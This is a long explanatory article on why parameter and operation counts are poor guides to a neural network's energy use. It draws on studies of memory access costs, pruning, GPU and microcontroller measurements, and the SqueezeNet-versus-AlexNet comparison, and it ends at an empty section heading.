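# Why counts of operations and parameters are a poor guide to a neural network's energy use

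## How operations, parameters and energy are counted

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. Most of the numbers it multiplies by are weights, which it learns from examples. People often estimate how much electricity a network uses from its design alone, by counting its operations or its stored numbers and converting the count into energy. This is a count-based estimate, whereas metered energy comes from physically measuring power over time.

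### Operations and parameters

An artificial neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products to get a weighted sum and passes that sum through a simple non-linear function, as the hardware tutorial *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* (Sze, Chen and colleagues, 2017) explains. Multiplying one input by its weight and adding the product to the running sum is one multiply-accumulate operation, or MAC. A network's parameters are the numbers it learns in training. They consist of the weights and a few constants called biases, which the network adds to the sums.

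FLOPs are floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications a computer performs on numbers with a fractional part. The term refers to a total, while FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, is a measure of hardware speed. A multiply-add (MAC) contains one multiplication and one addition, so it usually counts as two FLOPs, but usage varies. Desislavov, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2021), in *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference*, found that computer-vision papers tend to count a multiply-add as one operation, and doubled those papers' figures before comparing them with others. Barba Roque and Cruz (2026), in *FLOPs vs Real Work*, tried to replicate an earlier study of running times and found that its published code had left the factor of two out of the operation count.

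For example, a grey-scale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 values. A fully connected layer that takes this image as input and has ten outputs needs one weight per pixel for each output, or 7,840 weights, and ten biases bring the total to 7,850 parameters. The layer uses each weight once per image, so it performs 7,840 MACs, or 15,680 FLOPs, ignoring the ten bias additions.

Now feed the same image to a convolution, a layer that slides small filters across the picture and applies the same weights at every position. With eight filters of 3 by 3 pixels, the layer has 72 weights and eight biases, 80 parameters in all. The operation count follows from the formula that Barba Roque and Cruz give:

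FLOPs = 2 × filter height × filter width × input channels × output channels × image height × image width

A grey-scale image has one input channel, and eight filters produce eight output channels. If the layer pads the image so that the output has the same height and width as the input, the formula gives 112,896 FLOPs, or 56,448 MACs. The convolution has about 1% of the fully connected layer's parameters but performs seven times as many operations. Doubling the image's height and width would quadruple the operations, while the number of parameters would stay at 80.

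### Where the two counts part

Real networks show the same split. AlexNet, the image classifier that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, has five convolutional layers and three fully connected layers. Sze and colleagues count 96% of its weights but only 8% of its MACs in the fully connected layers. ResNet-50, a later classifier built almost entirely from convolutions, has fewer than half as many weights as AlexNet but needs more than five times as many MACs.

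*The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) examines this divergence. The "misnomer" is the habit of calling a model efficient because of one favourable cost figure when it would rank differently on another. One example is the Universal Transformer, a variant of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It reuses one set of layer weights at successive depths. This reduces the parameter count, but the network still performs the operations of every pass.

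Mixture-of-experts models, by contrast, store many more parameters than they use on any one token. They contain many interchangeable blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token through only a few of them. Suppose a layer has 64 experts, each the same size as the block they replace in an ordinary layer, and the router picks one per token. The layer stores 64 times as many parameters as that block but does about the same arithmetic per token. The parameters a token passes through are called active parameters. When Dehghani and colleagues compared standard, Universal and mixture-of-experts transformers, ranking them by parameters reversed the order given by FLOPs.

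Their widest gap comes from two versions of one design. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. The model they tested processes 785 tokens per image when the patches are 8 pixels a side and 17 when they are 64 pixels a side. The version with larger patches has slightly more parameters but needs about 1/84 of the operations.

| Network or layer | Parameters | MACs per image | MACs per parameter |
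|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected example | 7,850 | 7,840 | 1 |
| Convolution example | 80 | 56,448 | 706 |
| AlexNet, fully connected layers | 58.6 million | 58.6 million | 1 |
| AlexNet, convolutional layers | 2.3 million | 666 million | 290 |
| ResNet-50 | 25.5 million | 3.9 billion | 153 |
| Vision transformer, 64-pixel patches | 95.3 million | 0.93 billion | 10 |
| Vision transformer, 8-pixel patches | 86.5 million | 78.5 billion | 908 |

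The AlexNet and ResNet figures are from Sze and colleagues. The vision transformer figures are from Dehghani and colleagues, who label them FLOPs, though the values are consistent with counting each multiply-add as one operation.

Two networks with similar numbers of parameters and operations can run at different speeds. Dehghani and colleagues built one vision transformer with 48 narrow layers and another with 12 wide ones. The two had 93 and 102 million parameters and practically the same number of operations, but the deep one took 0.64 milliseconds per image and the wide one 0.35. A chip can do the work within a wide layer in parallel, but it has to run the layers one after another. These figures measure time rather than energy, but a chip draws power for as long as it runs.

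Parameter counts have nonetheless stayed popular, with some justification. Across the models that Desislavov and colleagues collected, the correlation between parameters and FLOPs was 0.994 for transformers and 0.772 for convolutional networks. A plain transformer uses nearly every weight once per token, so at a fixed input length its operations rise almost in proportion to its parameters. Designers also tend to increase depth, width and image size together. Either count may therefore be adequate for comparing models within one family, but comparisons across families can mislead. In *Optimising for Energy Efficiency and Performance in Machine Learning* (2026), parameters, FLOPs, running time and energy all rose linearly with the number of layers as a simple network grew from one layer to 30. Under other design changes, these measures did not stay in proportion, and the paper concludes that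 parameter count should not be used as a proxy for energy.

### Energy and the measurement boundary

Energy is measured in joules and power in watts, and one watt is one joule per second. A watt-hour is the energy a one-watt device uses in an hour, or 3,600 joules. If a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large networks, draws a steady 400 watts for an hour, it uses 400 watt-hours, or 1.44 million joules.

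An energy figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether it covers training or inference. Training adjusts the network's weights using many examples, and inference runs the finished network on new inputs. Training uses more energy per example because the machine must also work backwards through the network to calculate how each weight contributed to the error. Henderson, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards the Systematic Reporting of the Energy and Carbon Footprints*, observe that training often uses the most energy in research, while inference often uses the most in commercial services that run a model millions of times a day.

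Energy use also depends on batch size, the number of inputs or requests processed together. With 64 images in a batch, a chip can fetch a weight from memory once and use it 64 times, so the energy per image can fall while the operations per image stay the same. Operation counts also leave out precision, the number format. BF16 takes 16 bits per value and FP8 takes 8, so a chip working in FP8 moves half as many bytes to do the same number of multiplications. In *CARB* (2026), a study of convolutional networks, changing only the precision shifted the energy per operation by a factor of up to 1.37. The same study found a correlation of 0.91 between FLOPs and energy, which is strong but still allows errors of that size in a single estimate.

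An energy figure also depends on the measurement boundary, which may take in only the chip, the whole server, or the data centre with its cooling. Henderson and colleagues cite a 2015 survey in which servers and storage took only 26% of a data centre's power and cooling took 50%. At those shares, the data centre uses nearly four joules for every joule used by servers and storage, though efficient modern data centres have far lower overheads. Their software reads the power of processors, GPUs and memory, and accounts for the rest with a multiplier called power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a data centre's total energy to that of its computing equipment. Many current studies cover less equipment. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), for instance, mainly reports the energy of the accelerator chips, and leaves out the complete system and the data centre.

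Which components an energy measurement covers depends in part on the instrument. A typical sensor on a GPU board measures the current in the chip's supply line, often from the voltage drop across a known resistor, and multiplies it by the supply voltage to get power. Software reads that value many times a second, multiplies each reading by the time until the next one and adds up the results to get energy. A wall meter sits between the socket and the machine, where it samples the mains voltage and current together and adds up their product over time. Its total therefore includes the energy used by fans, memory and the main processor, as well as the heat lost in the power supply, but it doesn't show how much each component or program used. Both instruments have measurement errors.

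### From operations to joules

Two conversions turn an operation count into energy. The simpler one, formula (a), puts a fixed price on each operation:

(a) energy = operations × energy per operation

Barba Roque and Cruz describe the same reasoning, using a fixed time per operation, and call it naive. Their main objection is that the formula adds up the time for each operation, while a GPU with spare capacity can perform many multiplications together in the time of one. Two networks with equal counts can therefore differ in time and energy.

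Formula (a) also assumes that every operation uses the same amount of energy, regardless of its precision or layer, and that the machine uses none while it waits. Its weakest assumption may be that moving data takes no energy, or at least that this energy rises in proportion to the arithmetic. Each MAC needs three memory reads and one write. Sze and colleagues calculate that AlexNet's 724 million MACs would require nearly 3 billion accesses to off-chip main memory if no data were reused on the chip, and only 61 million with the best possible reuse. The operation count is the same in both cases, but one such access can take several orders of magnitude more energy than a computation.

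Formula (b) takes its price from the chip's data sheet:

(b) energy = (operations ÷ peak FLOP/s) × thermal design power

Dividing a model's FLOPs by the chip's peak FLOP/s gives the time the chip would need at top speed. Multiplying that time by the chip's thermal design power (TDP), the maximum sustained power the maker rates it for, estimates the energy used. Desislavov and colleagues used this method to trace the energy of one inference across a decade of models and GPUs. They write it as FLOPs divided by the chip's FLOP/s per watt, which is equivalent because FLOP/s per watt are FLOPs per joule.

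An energy estimate based on a chip's peak speed depends on which peak is used. ResNet-50 needs 3.9 billion MACs, or 7.8 billion FLOPs, to process an image. Nvidia's A100, a data-centre GPU from 2020, has a TDP of 400 watts and a peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s on its tensor cores, which are circuits built for low-precision matrix multiplication. At that speed and power, an image would take 25 millionths of a second and 0.01 joules. The same data sheet gives a peak of 19.5 trillion FLOP/s for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which raises the estimate sixteenfold, to 0.16 joules.

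Tensor cores cannot perform every operation in a network, so Desislavov and colleagues used the speeds Nvidia had published for real models and lowered their estimate of the A100's efficiency on convolutional networks from 780 billion FLOPs per joule to 131 billion. With this correction, ResNet-50 needs 0.06 joules per image, six times the uncorrected figure. The corrected figure uses measured speed, but its power value is still the A100's rated 400 watts.

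Formula (b) is really formula (a) with a price from the manufacturer, about 1.3 trillionths of a joule per FLOP for the A100's tensor cores. It shares all the assumptions of (a) and adds several more:

- The chip runs at its peak speed throughout, which means a utilisation of 100%. Henderson and colleagues mention an earlier estimate of training compute that assumed 33% for GPUs; at that rate the time triples, and so does the energy if power stays at the rated level.
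- The chip draws exactly its TDP. A chip that is waiting for data usually draws less, which offsets part of the error in the time, though nothing guarantees that the two errors cancel.
- Software makes no difference, although frameworks and drivers vary in how well they use the same chip.
- The main processor, memory outside the GPU's own package, fans and cooling lie outside the sum, unless someone adds a multiplier for them.

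Henderson and colleagues found that estimates of this kind can be significantly inaccurate. Desislavov and colleagues defend theirs as a way to show trends over years on a logarithmic scale, where an error of a few times matters little. They say that precise figures would require measuring each network's power on its original hardware and software. That defence is reasonable, but it does not cover using the formula to estimate the energy use of a single model. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) similarly criticises the estimates for relying largely on theoretical efficiency, which leaves their accuracy for practical workloads uncertain.

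### The case for counting

In *Green AI*, Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019) made the best-known argument for operation counts. They wanted the field to use less energy, and objected that researchers were using ever more computation to improve accuracy and seldom reporting how much they used. In their sample of 60 papers from three leading conferences, a large majority aimed at accuracy. Only 10% of the papers from the empirical conference on language and 20% from the one on computer vision argued for a new efficiency result. They proposed that papers report the computation behind a result, and wanted a measure that would be stable between laboratories, over time and across hardware.

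Schwartz and colleagues considered several measures. Carbon emissions depend on the local electricity supply. Electricity use depends on the chip, so newer GPUs can make a model look more efficient. Running time varies with the hardware and with whatever else the machine is doing. The number of parameters doesn't depend on hardware, but models with similar numbers of them often do different amounts of work. They chose the total number of floating-point operations (FPO), which anyone can calculate from a model's design by assigning a value to one addition and one multiplication and adding up the operations. They argued that FPO is tied to the energy a model consumes and strongly correlated with its running time, though they later changed "strongly" to "often".

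Operation counts can also be added up across a project's experiments. Schwartz and colleagues treat the resources needed to produce a result as proportional to E × D × H, where E is the amount needed to process one example, D is the size of the training set and H is the number of experiments run to tune the model's settings. If E is an operation count, a reader can compare whole research projects, including the failed trials, even if the projects ran on different machines years apart.

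The practical argument for using counts is stronger still. Measuring energy requires special software and direct access to the hardware, and a designer choosing between networks that haven't been built yet can't measure their energy use. Henderson and colleagues sampled 100 papers from the 2019 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that one measured energy in any way, while 17 gave some measure of computational work. Energy measurements were therefore unavailable for most models published in that period, and a count was the only realistic substitute.

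Schwartz and colleagues acknowledged that FPO ignores memory use, which can add to energy consumption, and that two implementations of the same model can do very different amounts of work. The count is still a valid measure of the arithmetic in a design. However, the energy a model uses, in joules, also depends on the machine and software running it, so a hardware-independent count is not enough to determine it.

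## SqueezeNet and AlexNet: fewer weights, more energy

SqueezeNet is an image classifier designed to be small. It is about as accurate as AlexNet with roughly a fiftieth of the weights, but Yang, Chen and Sze (2016), in *Designing Energy-Efficient Convolutional Neural Networks using Energy-Aware Pruning*, estimated that it uses 33% more energy per image. They belonged to an MIT group that was building a low-power chip for neural networks and working out how much of a network's energy goes into data movement, meaning reading and writing weights and intermediate results.

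### The cost of one multiply-accumulate

For each MAC, a chip reads a weight, an input value (an activation) and the running sum so far (a partial sum), then writes back the updated sum. The energy of these four accesses depends on where the chip stores the numbers.

*Eyeriss* (Chen, Emer and Sze, 2016) describes a chip with several levels of storage. Each arithmetic unit has its own small register file and can also receive values from neighbouring units. All the units share a larger buffer on the chip, and the main memory, or DRAM, is off the chip. The table gives the energy of one access at each level as a multiple of the energy of one MAC, for a commercial 65-nanometre manufacturing process.

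| Step | Relative energy |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic of one MAC | 1 |
| Access to the unit's own register file (about 0.5 kB) | 1 |
| Transfer from a neighbouring unit | 2 |
| Access to the on-chip buffer (over 100 kB) | 6 |
| Access to external memory (DRAM) | 200 |

One MAC uses 801 units of energy if all four accesses go to DRAM, 800 for the accesses and one for the arithmetic. It uses five units if all four go to the register file.

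The difference between these extremes depends on how often the chip can use a number after fetching it. Suppose the activation and the partial sum are already in the register file. Their two reads and one write take three units of energy, and the arithmetic takes one. Fetching a weight from DRAM and using it once takes 200 units, which brings the MAC to 204. If the chip uses the weight 1,000 times, it spends 200 units on the fetch and one on each register read, or 1,200 in all. That is 1.2 units per use, so each MAC takes 5.2 units, about a fortieth as much.

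The register file is often too small to hold a weight until the chip has finished with it. Chen and colleagues allow for this by splitting the uses of a value among the four levels:

energy = 200a + 6ab + 2abc + abcd

Here a is the number of times the chip reads the value from DRAM, b the number of times it reads each of those copies from the buffer, and c and d the corresponding numbers for transfers between units and for register reads. The chip uses the value a × b × c × d times. If a is 1 and b, c and d are each 10, the 1,000 uses take 1,460 units of energy. If the chip instead reads the value from DRAM ten times and uses it 100 times from the register file after each read, the same 1,000 uses take 3,080 units.

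### Three kinds of reuse

How often a chip can reuse a number depends on the layer's shape. *A Method to Estimate the Energy Consumption of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes three kinds of reuse. It uses "feature map" to mean a grid of activations that a layer takes in or produces.

- **Convolutional reuse:** a filter slides across the feature map, so each of its weights meets many activations and each activation meets several weights of the same filter.
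- **Feature-map reuse:** all the filters in a layer read the same input, so the chip can use each activation once for every filter.
- **Filter reuse:** each weight serves all the images in a batch.

AlexNet's third convolutional layer has 384 filters, each 3 by 3, and produces feature maps of 13 by 13. Each weight takes part in 169 MACs per image, one for each output position. A typical activation takes part in nine MACs for each filter, or 3,456 in all. The first fully connected layer has no convolutional reuse. Each activation still contributes to 4,096 outputs, but each weight is used in only one MAC per image, so a fetched weight can be reused only across the images in a batch.

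No chip can exploit all of this reuse at once, because weights, activations and partial sums have to share the same storage. If a chip keeps more of the feature map in that storage, it can use each weight more times per fetch. But this leaves room for fewer filters, so the chip has to fetch the activations more often. Larger filters also take up more space. Two layers with the same number of MACs can therefore need very different amounts of DRAM traffic.

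### From reuse to an energy estimate

Yang and colleagues estimate the energy of each layer as the sum of two terms:

E = E_comp + E_data

E_comp is the number of MACs multiplied by the energy of one MAC, which is the count-based formula from the previous section. E_data is the number of bits the chip reads or writes at each level of storage, multiplied by the energy per bit at that level and summed over all levels. To find the bit counts, a program searches for the way to split the layer's data into chunks that uses the least energy and fits in the available storage. The estimate therefore assumes a well-organised schedule, and a chip with poorer software would use more energy.

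The method also accounts for precision and zeros. Halving the bits in both weights and activations cuts the energy of a multiplication to a quarter but, if the schedule stays the same, only halves the number of bits to move. Many activations are zero because the networks replace negative values with zero, and the method assumes that the chip skips any MAC with a zero input. If half the activations and 40% of the weights are non-zero, 20% of the MACs remain. The full calculation needs a simulator because the positions of the zeros affect how well the data compress. A faster version that uses only the number of zeros came within 3% of the simulator on AlexNet and GoogLeNet.

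### What the estimates show

The next table gives Yang, Chen and Sze's energy estimates for AlexNet, SqueezeNet and GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014 that is deeper and more accurate than the other two. It also includes pruned versions, in which they or earlier researchers had set some weights to zero. The estimates are for a battery-powered accelerator using 16-bit values. Yang, Chen and Sze based the energy of each operation and memory access on chip measurements, but they did not measure the energy used by the networks themselves. One unit is again the energy of one MAC, and the last column is the energy divided by the number of MACs.

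| Network | Non-zero weights (millions) | MACs not skipped, per image (millions) | Energy per image (billion units) | Energy per MAC (units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 60.95 | 371 | 3.97 | 10.7 |
| AlexNet, pruned by weight size | 6.79 | 179 | 1.85 | 10.3 |
| AlexNet, pruned by energy | 5.73 | 56 | 1.06 | 18.9 |
| SqueezeNet | 1.24 | 451 | 5.28 | 11.7 |
| SqueezeNet, pruned by weight size | 0.42 | 330 | 4.61 | 14.0 |
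| SqueezeNet, pruned by energy | 0.35 | 193 | 3.99 | 20.7 |
| GoogLeNet | 6.99 | 741 | 7.63 | 10.3 |
| GoogLeNet, pruned by energy | 2.37 | 216 | 4.76 | 22.0 |

Yang and colleagues report that AlexNet has 51.8 times as many weights as SqueezeNet. But SqueezeNet has 2.3 times as many layers, most of them convolutional, and its feature maps stay large until the last few layers. Moving those feature maps takes more energy than having fewer weights saves.

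SqueezeNet also performs 22% more MACs than AlexNet, so an operation count would have ranked the two networks correctly and predicted most of the 33% difference in energy. The three unpruned networks all use between 10.3 and 11.7 units of energy per MAC. The comparison therefore undermines parameter counts much more than operation counts as a guide to energy use. However, the table excludes the MACs that the chip skips. AlexNet's design has 724 million MACs, nearly twice the number in the table, and the share skipped depends on the activations that real images produce.

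Arithmetic accounts for about a tenth of the energy in each of the three unpruned networks. For GoogLeNet, Yang and colleagues attribute 10% to arithmetic and 68% to moving feature maps, which leaves about a fifth for moving weights. An operation count can still track total energy when data movement grows in proportion to arithmetic, as it roughly does across these networks.

Within a single network, a layer's share of the weights can differ widely from its share of the energy. AlexNet's fully connected layers hold 96% of its weights and perform only 8% of its MACs, but use 28% of its energy. Judging by parameter count would overstate their share of the energy more than threefold, and judging by operation count would understate it by about the same factor. Using the weights in these layers takes a lot of energy because each fetch from DRAM supports so few MACs. The convolutional layers have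 few weights but use them repeatedly, so moving weights takes about as much energy in total there as in the fully connected layers. They also have far larger feature maps to move.

The ranking of SqueezeNet and AlexNet depends on batch size. Yang, Chen and Sze assumed batches of 44 images for AlexNet and 48 for the other two networks. With one image at a time, fetching all 58.6 million weights of AlexNet's fully connected layers from DRAM would use up to 11.7 billion units of energy, more than twice SqueezeNet's total. Skipping zero activations would lower that figure, but AlexNet could well end up using more energy than SqueezeNet.

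### Pruning by energy

Pruning is a practical way to test the difference between counting weights and estimating energy. The usual method, magnitude-based pruning, removes the weights closest to zero, regardless of how much energy each one uses, and then retrains the network to recover its accuracy.

Yang, Chen and Sze instead estimated the energy use of every layer and pruned the layers that used the most first. Each round of pruning lowers accuracy, and the total accuracy loss is limited, so more weights can be removed from the layers pruned first. Within a layer, their algorithm first removes slightly too many small weights, for example 35% when the target is 30%. It then restores the ones that do most to correct the layer's output and adjusts the remaining weights to reduce the error further. Once every layer has been pruned, the algorithm retrains the whole network and repeats the cycle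 until accuracy falls to a set limit.

Magnitude-based pruning reduced AlexNet to 11% of its original weights and 47% of its original energy use. Energy-aware pruning reduced it to 9% of the weights and 27% of the energy. The two pruned networks are almost the same size, but the second uses 43% less energy because the methods removed different weights. Both removed 91% or 92% of the weights in the two largest fully connected layers, but in the first convolutional layer, magnitude-based pruning removed 16% and energy-aware pruning removed 83%.

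The restoring and adjusting steps would probably help under any pruning order, so not all of the gain comes from using energy as the guide. The paper does not separate the two effects. The energy-aware version of AlexNet is also slightly less accurate. Its five best guesses include the right answer for 79.6% of images, compared with 80.4% for the magnitude-pruned version.

The pruned networks, unlike the unpruned ones, also provide evidence that operation counts are a poor guide to energy use. Energy-pruned GoogLeNet performs 35% fewer MACs than magnitude-pruned SqueezeNet but uses 3% more energy. Across the five pruned networks, energy per MAC ranges from 10.3 to 22.0 units. Pruning reduces arithmetic more than data movement, because the chip must still fetch an activation if any weight that uses it remains. Energy-aware pruning removed 72% of SqueezeNet's weights and 57% of its MACs, but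 reduced its energy use by only 24%.

Yang, Chen and Sze cut the number of categories that AlexNet had to recognise from 1,000 to 100 and then to ten, pruning the weights it no longer needed. The number of weights fell the most, the number of MACs fell less, and energy use fell the least. For ten categories, they could remove almost every weight in the fully connected layers, but those layers had used little of the energy.

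### Checks against hardware

The MIT group built the chip, and Chen, Krishna and colleagues (2017), in a second paper titled *Eyeriss*, measured its power at 278 milliwatts while it ran AlexNet's convolutional layers at 34.7 images a second. That is 8 millijoules per image, excluding external memory. The chip needed 0.0029 DRAM accesses per MAC, compared with about four if it had reused no data. At 200 units each, these accesses add about 0.6 units to a MAC, less than the register accesses do. Most of the data-movement energy in convolutional layers therefore goes into a very large number of low-energy accesses. In fully connected layers, most of it goes into DRAM accesses.

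The measurements support part of the model. In both the estimate and the chip, the register files used about four times as much energy as the other on-chip parts combined. The measurements don't test the estimate of DRAM energy, because DRAM lies outside the chip. In a more detailed breakdown, from a simulation of the finished circuit, arithmetic accounted for less than 10% of the chip's power and data movement for up to 45%. The clock network, which carries the timing signal to every part of the chip, also used a lot of power, but the two-term estimate has no separate term for it.

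*Modeling Data Reuse in Deep Neural Networks by Taking Data-Types into Cognizance* (Jha and Mittal, 2020) reports measured power and running time for 25 image classifiers on two Nvidia GPUs. Multiplying the two shows that the original SqueezeNet used 0 to 8% more energy than AlexNet with one image at a time, and 58% to 72% more with batches of four. The SqueezeNet result therefore holds on quite different hardware, and AlexNet gains from larger batches, as expected from the reuse argument. SqueezeNet 1.1, a revised version that performs far fewer MACs per weight, used 16% to 28% less energy than AlexNet for single images and about the same in batches of four. Even the single-image saving is tiny compared with the difference in weights.

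Jha and Mittal also looked for a measure of reuse that predicts how many MACs a network performs per joule. The best fit counted activation reuse for 80% and weight reuse for 20%. Its correlation with measured efficiency was 0.85 to 0.88, compared with 0.62 to 0.70 for arithmetic intensity, which they define as MACs per stored weight and activation. They chose the 80/20 split using the same 25 networks, which somewhat inflates the correlation, but the result agrees with the MIT finding that feature maps matter more than weights.

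Data movement does not explain every unexpected result in their measurements. MobileNet-V2, a compact network for phones, performs fewer MACs than its predecessor MobileNet-V1 but used over 50% more energy on both GPUs. Jha and Mittal attribute this to poor data reuse. However, both networks drew only about four or five watts more than the idle GPUs, so at least half of the energy went into keeping the hardware on for longer.

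### Arithmetic and memory in current chips

The energy figures in the MIT table are a decade old, but the gap between arithmetic and external memory has hardly changed. *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026) lists the energy used by each component of Nvidia's A100. A 16-bit MAC on its tensor cores takes 1.4 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Reading one 16-bit value takes about 25 picojoules from the memory inside each core, 75 from the cache that the cores share and 210 from the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the chip. These reads use about 18, 54 and 150 times as much energy as one MAC.

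*From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026) uses energy figures for the H100, the A100's successor, in which an HBM read takes about as much energy as 180 MACs. The two ratios are not independent evidence, since both papers took their energy figures from measurements by Antepara and colleagues. The A100 figures also show that the energy per MAC varies even on one chip. The same 16-bit operation takes about 18 times as much energy on the A100's general-purpose vector units as on its tensor cores.

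The ratio has stayed high because arithmetic improved faster than memory. According to *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026), the energy of a 32-bit floating-point operation fell from 3.7 to 1.31 picojoules between the 45- and 7-nanometre generations of chips, while a 64-bit access to ordinary external memory stayed at about 1,300 picojoules. The same access to HBM takes 250 to 450. The A100 figures above come to about 840 picojoules for 64 bits, which is higher because they include moving the data across the GPU. Karfakis and colleagues attribute 4.6 picojoules per bit to the memory itself and 8.5 to the path on the chip.

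However, memory does not take most of the energy in every computation. In *Joule is FLOP*, Liu, Mo and colleagues (2026) studied the multiplication of two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices on Nvidia's newer B200 GPU. They combined power measurements with a model of the energy used by each event on the chip. With the standard software, data movement took 17.9% of the energy, including 8.0% for reads from the shared cache and 3.8% for reads from external memory. A better-organised program did the same arithmetic with 5.5% less total energy and cut the share for data movement to 12.6%. The 17.9% is not directly comparable with the MIT figures for GoogLeNet, because it covers data on its way to the cores, while the MIT figures also include the register reads next to each arithmetic unit.

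Data movement takes a small share of the energy here because each number in the input matrices is used in 8,192 MACs, so an operation count predicts energy fairly well. When Liu and colleagues applied a fixed energy per FLOP to heavy matrix computations on the B200, the error averaged 5.9% and reached at most 25%. A language model writing a single reply reuses data much less, because it must read its weights again for every token.

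## Small networks metered on a microcontroller, a CPU and a GPU

A microcontroller is a small, cheap computer on a single chip, of the kind that runs sensors and household appliances. It normally keeps a network's weights and activations in its own memory, which avoids energy-intensive accesses to external DRAM. It also has one core, a fixed clock speed and no data cache, so running time is simpler to predict than on a GPU, according to *µNAS* (2020). Lai, Suda and Chandra (2018), in *Not All Ops Are Created Equal!*, found that energy per operation still differed by up to five times between the layer types of one small network, even though an operation count should work well on such a chip.

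### Layer types on one chip

Lai, Suda and Chandra of Arm ran a small image classifier on a microcontroller board with Arm's Cortex-M7 processor and measured its power and speed. Power barely changed from one layer type to another, so the energy a layer used depended almost entirely on how long it took. Their companion paper, *CMSIS-NN* (Lai, Suda and Chandra, 2018), gives the time for each layer of such a classifier on the same board, counting a MAC as two operations.

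| Layer | Operations (millions) | Time (milliseconds) | Millions of operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 4.9 | 31.4 | 156 |
| Second convolution | 13.1 | 42.8 | 306 |
| Third convolution | 6.6 | 22.6 | 292 |
| Three pooling layers | 0.1 | 2.2 | 46 |
| Fully connected layer | 0.02 | 0.1 | about 200 |
| Whole network | 24.7 | 99.1 | 249 |

If every operation used the same amount of energy, the first convolution would account for 20% of the network's energy. But it takes 32% of the time, and so about 32% of the energy.

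The processor is fastest when it can use SIMD instructions, which apply one operation to several numbers at once. Here, each instruction performs two MACs. To use them for a convolution, the software first copies the patch of image under the filter into a column, a step called im2col, and then multiplies matrices. The copying takes time but adds nothing to the operation count. It takes a larger share of the time in the first convolution, where each output needs only 75 MACs, than in the second, where each needs 800. Max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small window, is slow because it consists of comparisons and branches, which SIMD MACs can't speed up.

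Lai and colleagues found that depthwise separable convolutions were the slowest of the layers made of MACs. MobileNet and similar networks use these layers to keep their MAC counts low. A depthwise step filters each channel separately, and a 1 by 1 convolution then mixes the channels. For 3 by 3 filters with 64 input and 64 output channels, this takes 7.9 times fewer MACs than an ordinary convolution. In *Measuring what Really Matters*, Heim, Biri and colleagues (2021) timed each type of convolution on a low-power Cortex-M4 board. With optimised software, a MAC took about 37 nanoseconds in an ordinary convolution, 25 in a 1 by 1 convolution and 415 in a depthwise one. At those rates the separable version is only about four times faster, roughly half the speedup expected from the MAC count.

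Heim and colleagues also metered energy use on three boards and found a correlation of 0.9995 between the running time and energy use of individual layers. They had expected layers with many memory accesses to use disproportionately more energy. They suspect that on these chips the accesses also lengthen the running time, so that time already reflects the extra energy.

Adding operations sometimes saves energy. The Arm software runs fastest when the number of channels is a multiple of four. In *MicroNets*, Banbury, Zhou and colleagues (2020) widened a convolution from 138 to 140 input and output channels, which added about 3% to its operations but cut its running time from 37.5 to 21.5 milliseconds.

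### Whole networks and the software that runs them

These differences partly average out over a whole network. Banbury and colleagues generated random networks from two templates, one for images and one for audio, and timed them on two microcontrollers. Within a template, running time rose almost linearly with operations, with an r² between 0.95 and 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. *µNAS* reports an r² of 0.975 for 1,000 random networks. Banbury and colleagues also measured the power of 400 image networks and found that its standard deviation was 0.7% of the mean. Once someone has measured a few networks from a template, an operation count therefore predicts the energy of the rest quite well. The energy per operation does not carry over to other templates, though. On the same chip, the audio networks ran about 40% more operations per second than the image networks.

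Layer types affect energy use even when the counts are close. Lai and colleagues compared five speech-recognition networks from one family, with similar accuracy and similar numbers of operations, and found that their energy use varied by 30%. The networks with more depthwise separable operations used more energy. Lai and colleagues conceded that counts of operations and parameters are enough to compare very different networks, such as AlexNet and MobileNet, and warned that other kinds of hardware could behave differently.

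Heim and colleagues' measurements can be used to check that concession. ResNet-20, an image classifier, performs 141 times as many operations as the simpler LeNet, and with optimised software it took 56 to 61 times as long. The operation count ranks the two correctly but overstates the difference in running time by a factor of about 2.4. ResNet-20 has only 3.4 times as many parameters, so the parameter count understates the difference by a factor of 16 or more. With unoptimised software, on the two boards that could hold it, ResNet-20 took 123 to 127 times as long as LeNet, close to the ratio of operations, so the optimisations had sped up ResNet-20 more than LeNet.

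Nguyen, Moëllic and Blayac (2023), in *Evaluation of Convolution Primitives for Embedded Neural Networks on 32-bit Microcontrollers*, also found that MACs predicted energy less accurately when they switched SIMD instructions on. Without SIMD, MACs, running time and energy were linearly related, with regression scores of at least 0.995. With SIMD, the score for MACs against energy fell to 0.932, while the score for running time against energy was still 0.999. The researchers attributed much of the change to data reuse, because the SIMD version saves more memory accesses in some layers than in others.

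Their measurements of a single convolution show how much software can change the energy when the chip and the operations stay the same:

| Program | Energy without compiler optimisation (mJ) | Energy with compiler optimisation (mJ) |
|---|---|---|
| Without SIMD | 63.9 | 45.7 |
| With SIMD | 82.0 | 7.2 |

The most and least efficient versions differ by a factor of 11. Raising the clock speed from 10 to 80 MHz cut the running time to an eighth but only roughly tripled the power, so the convolution used less than half the energy. Part of a chip's power draw does not depend on the work, and a slower chip draws that power for longer.

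### Servers training fully connected networks

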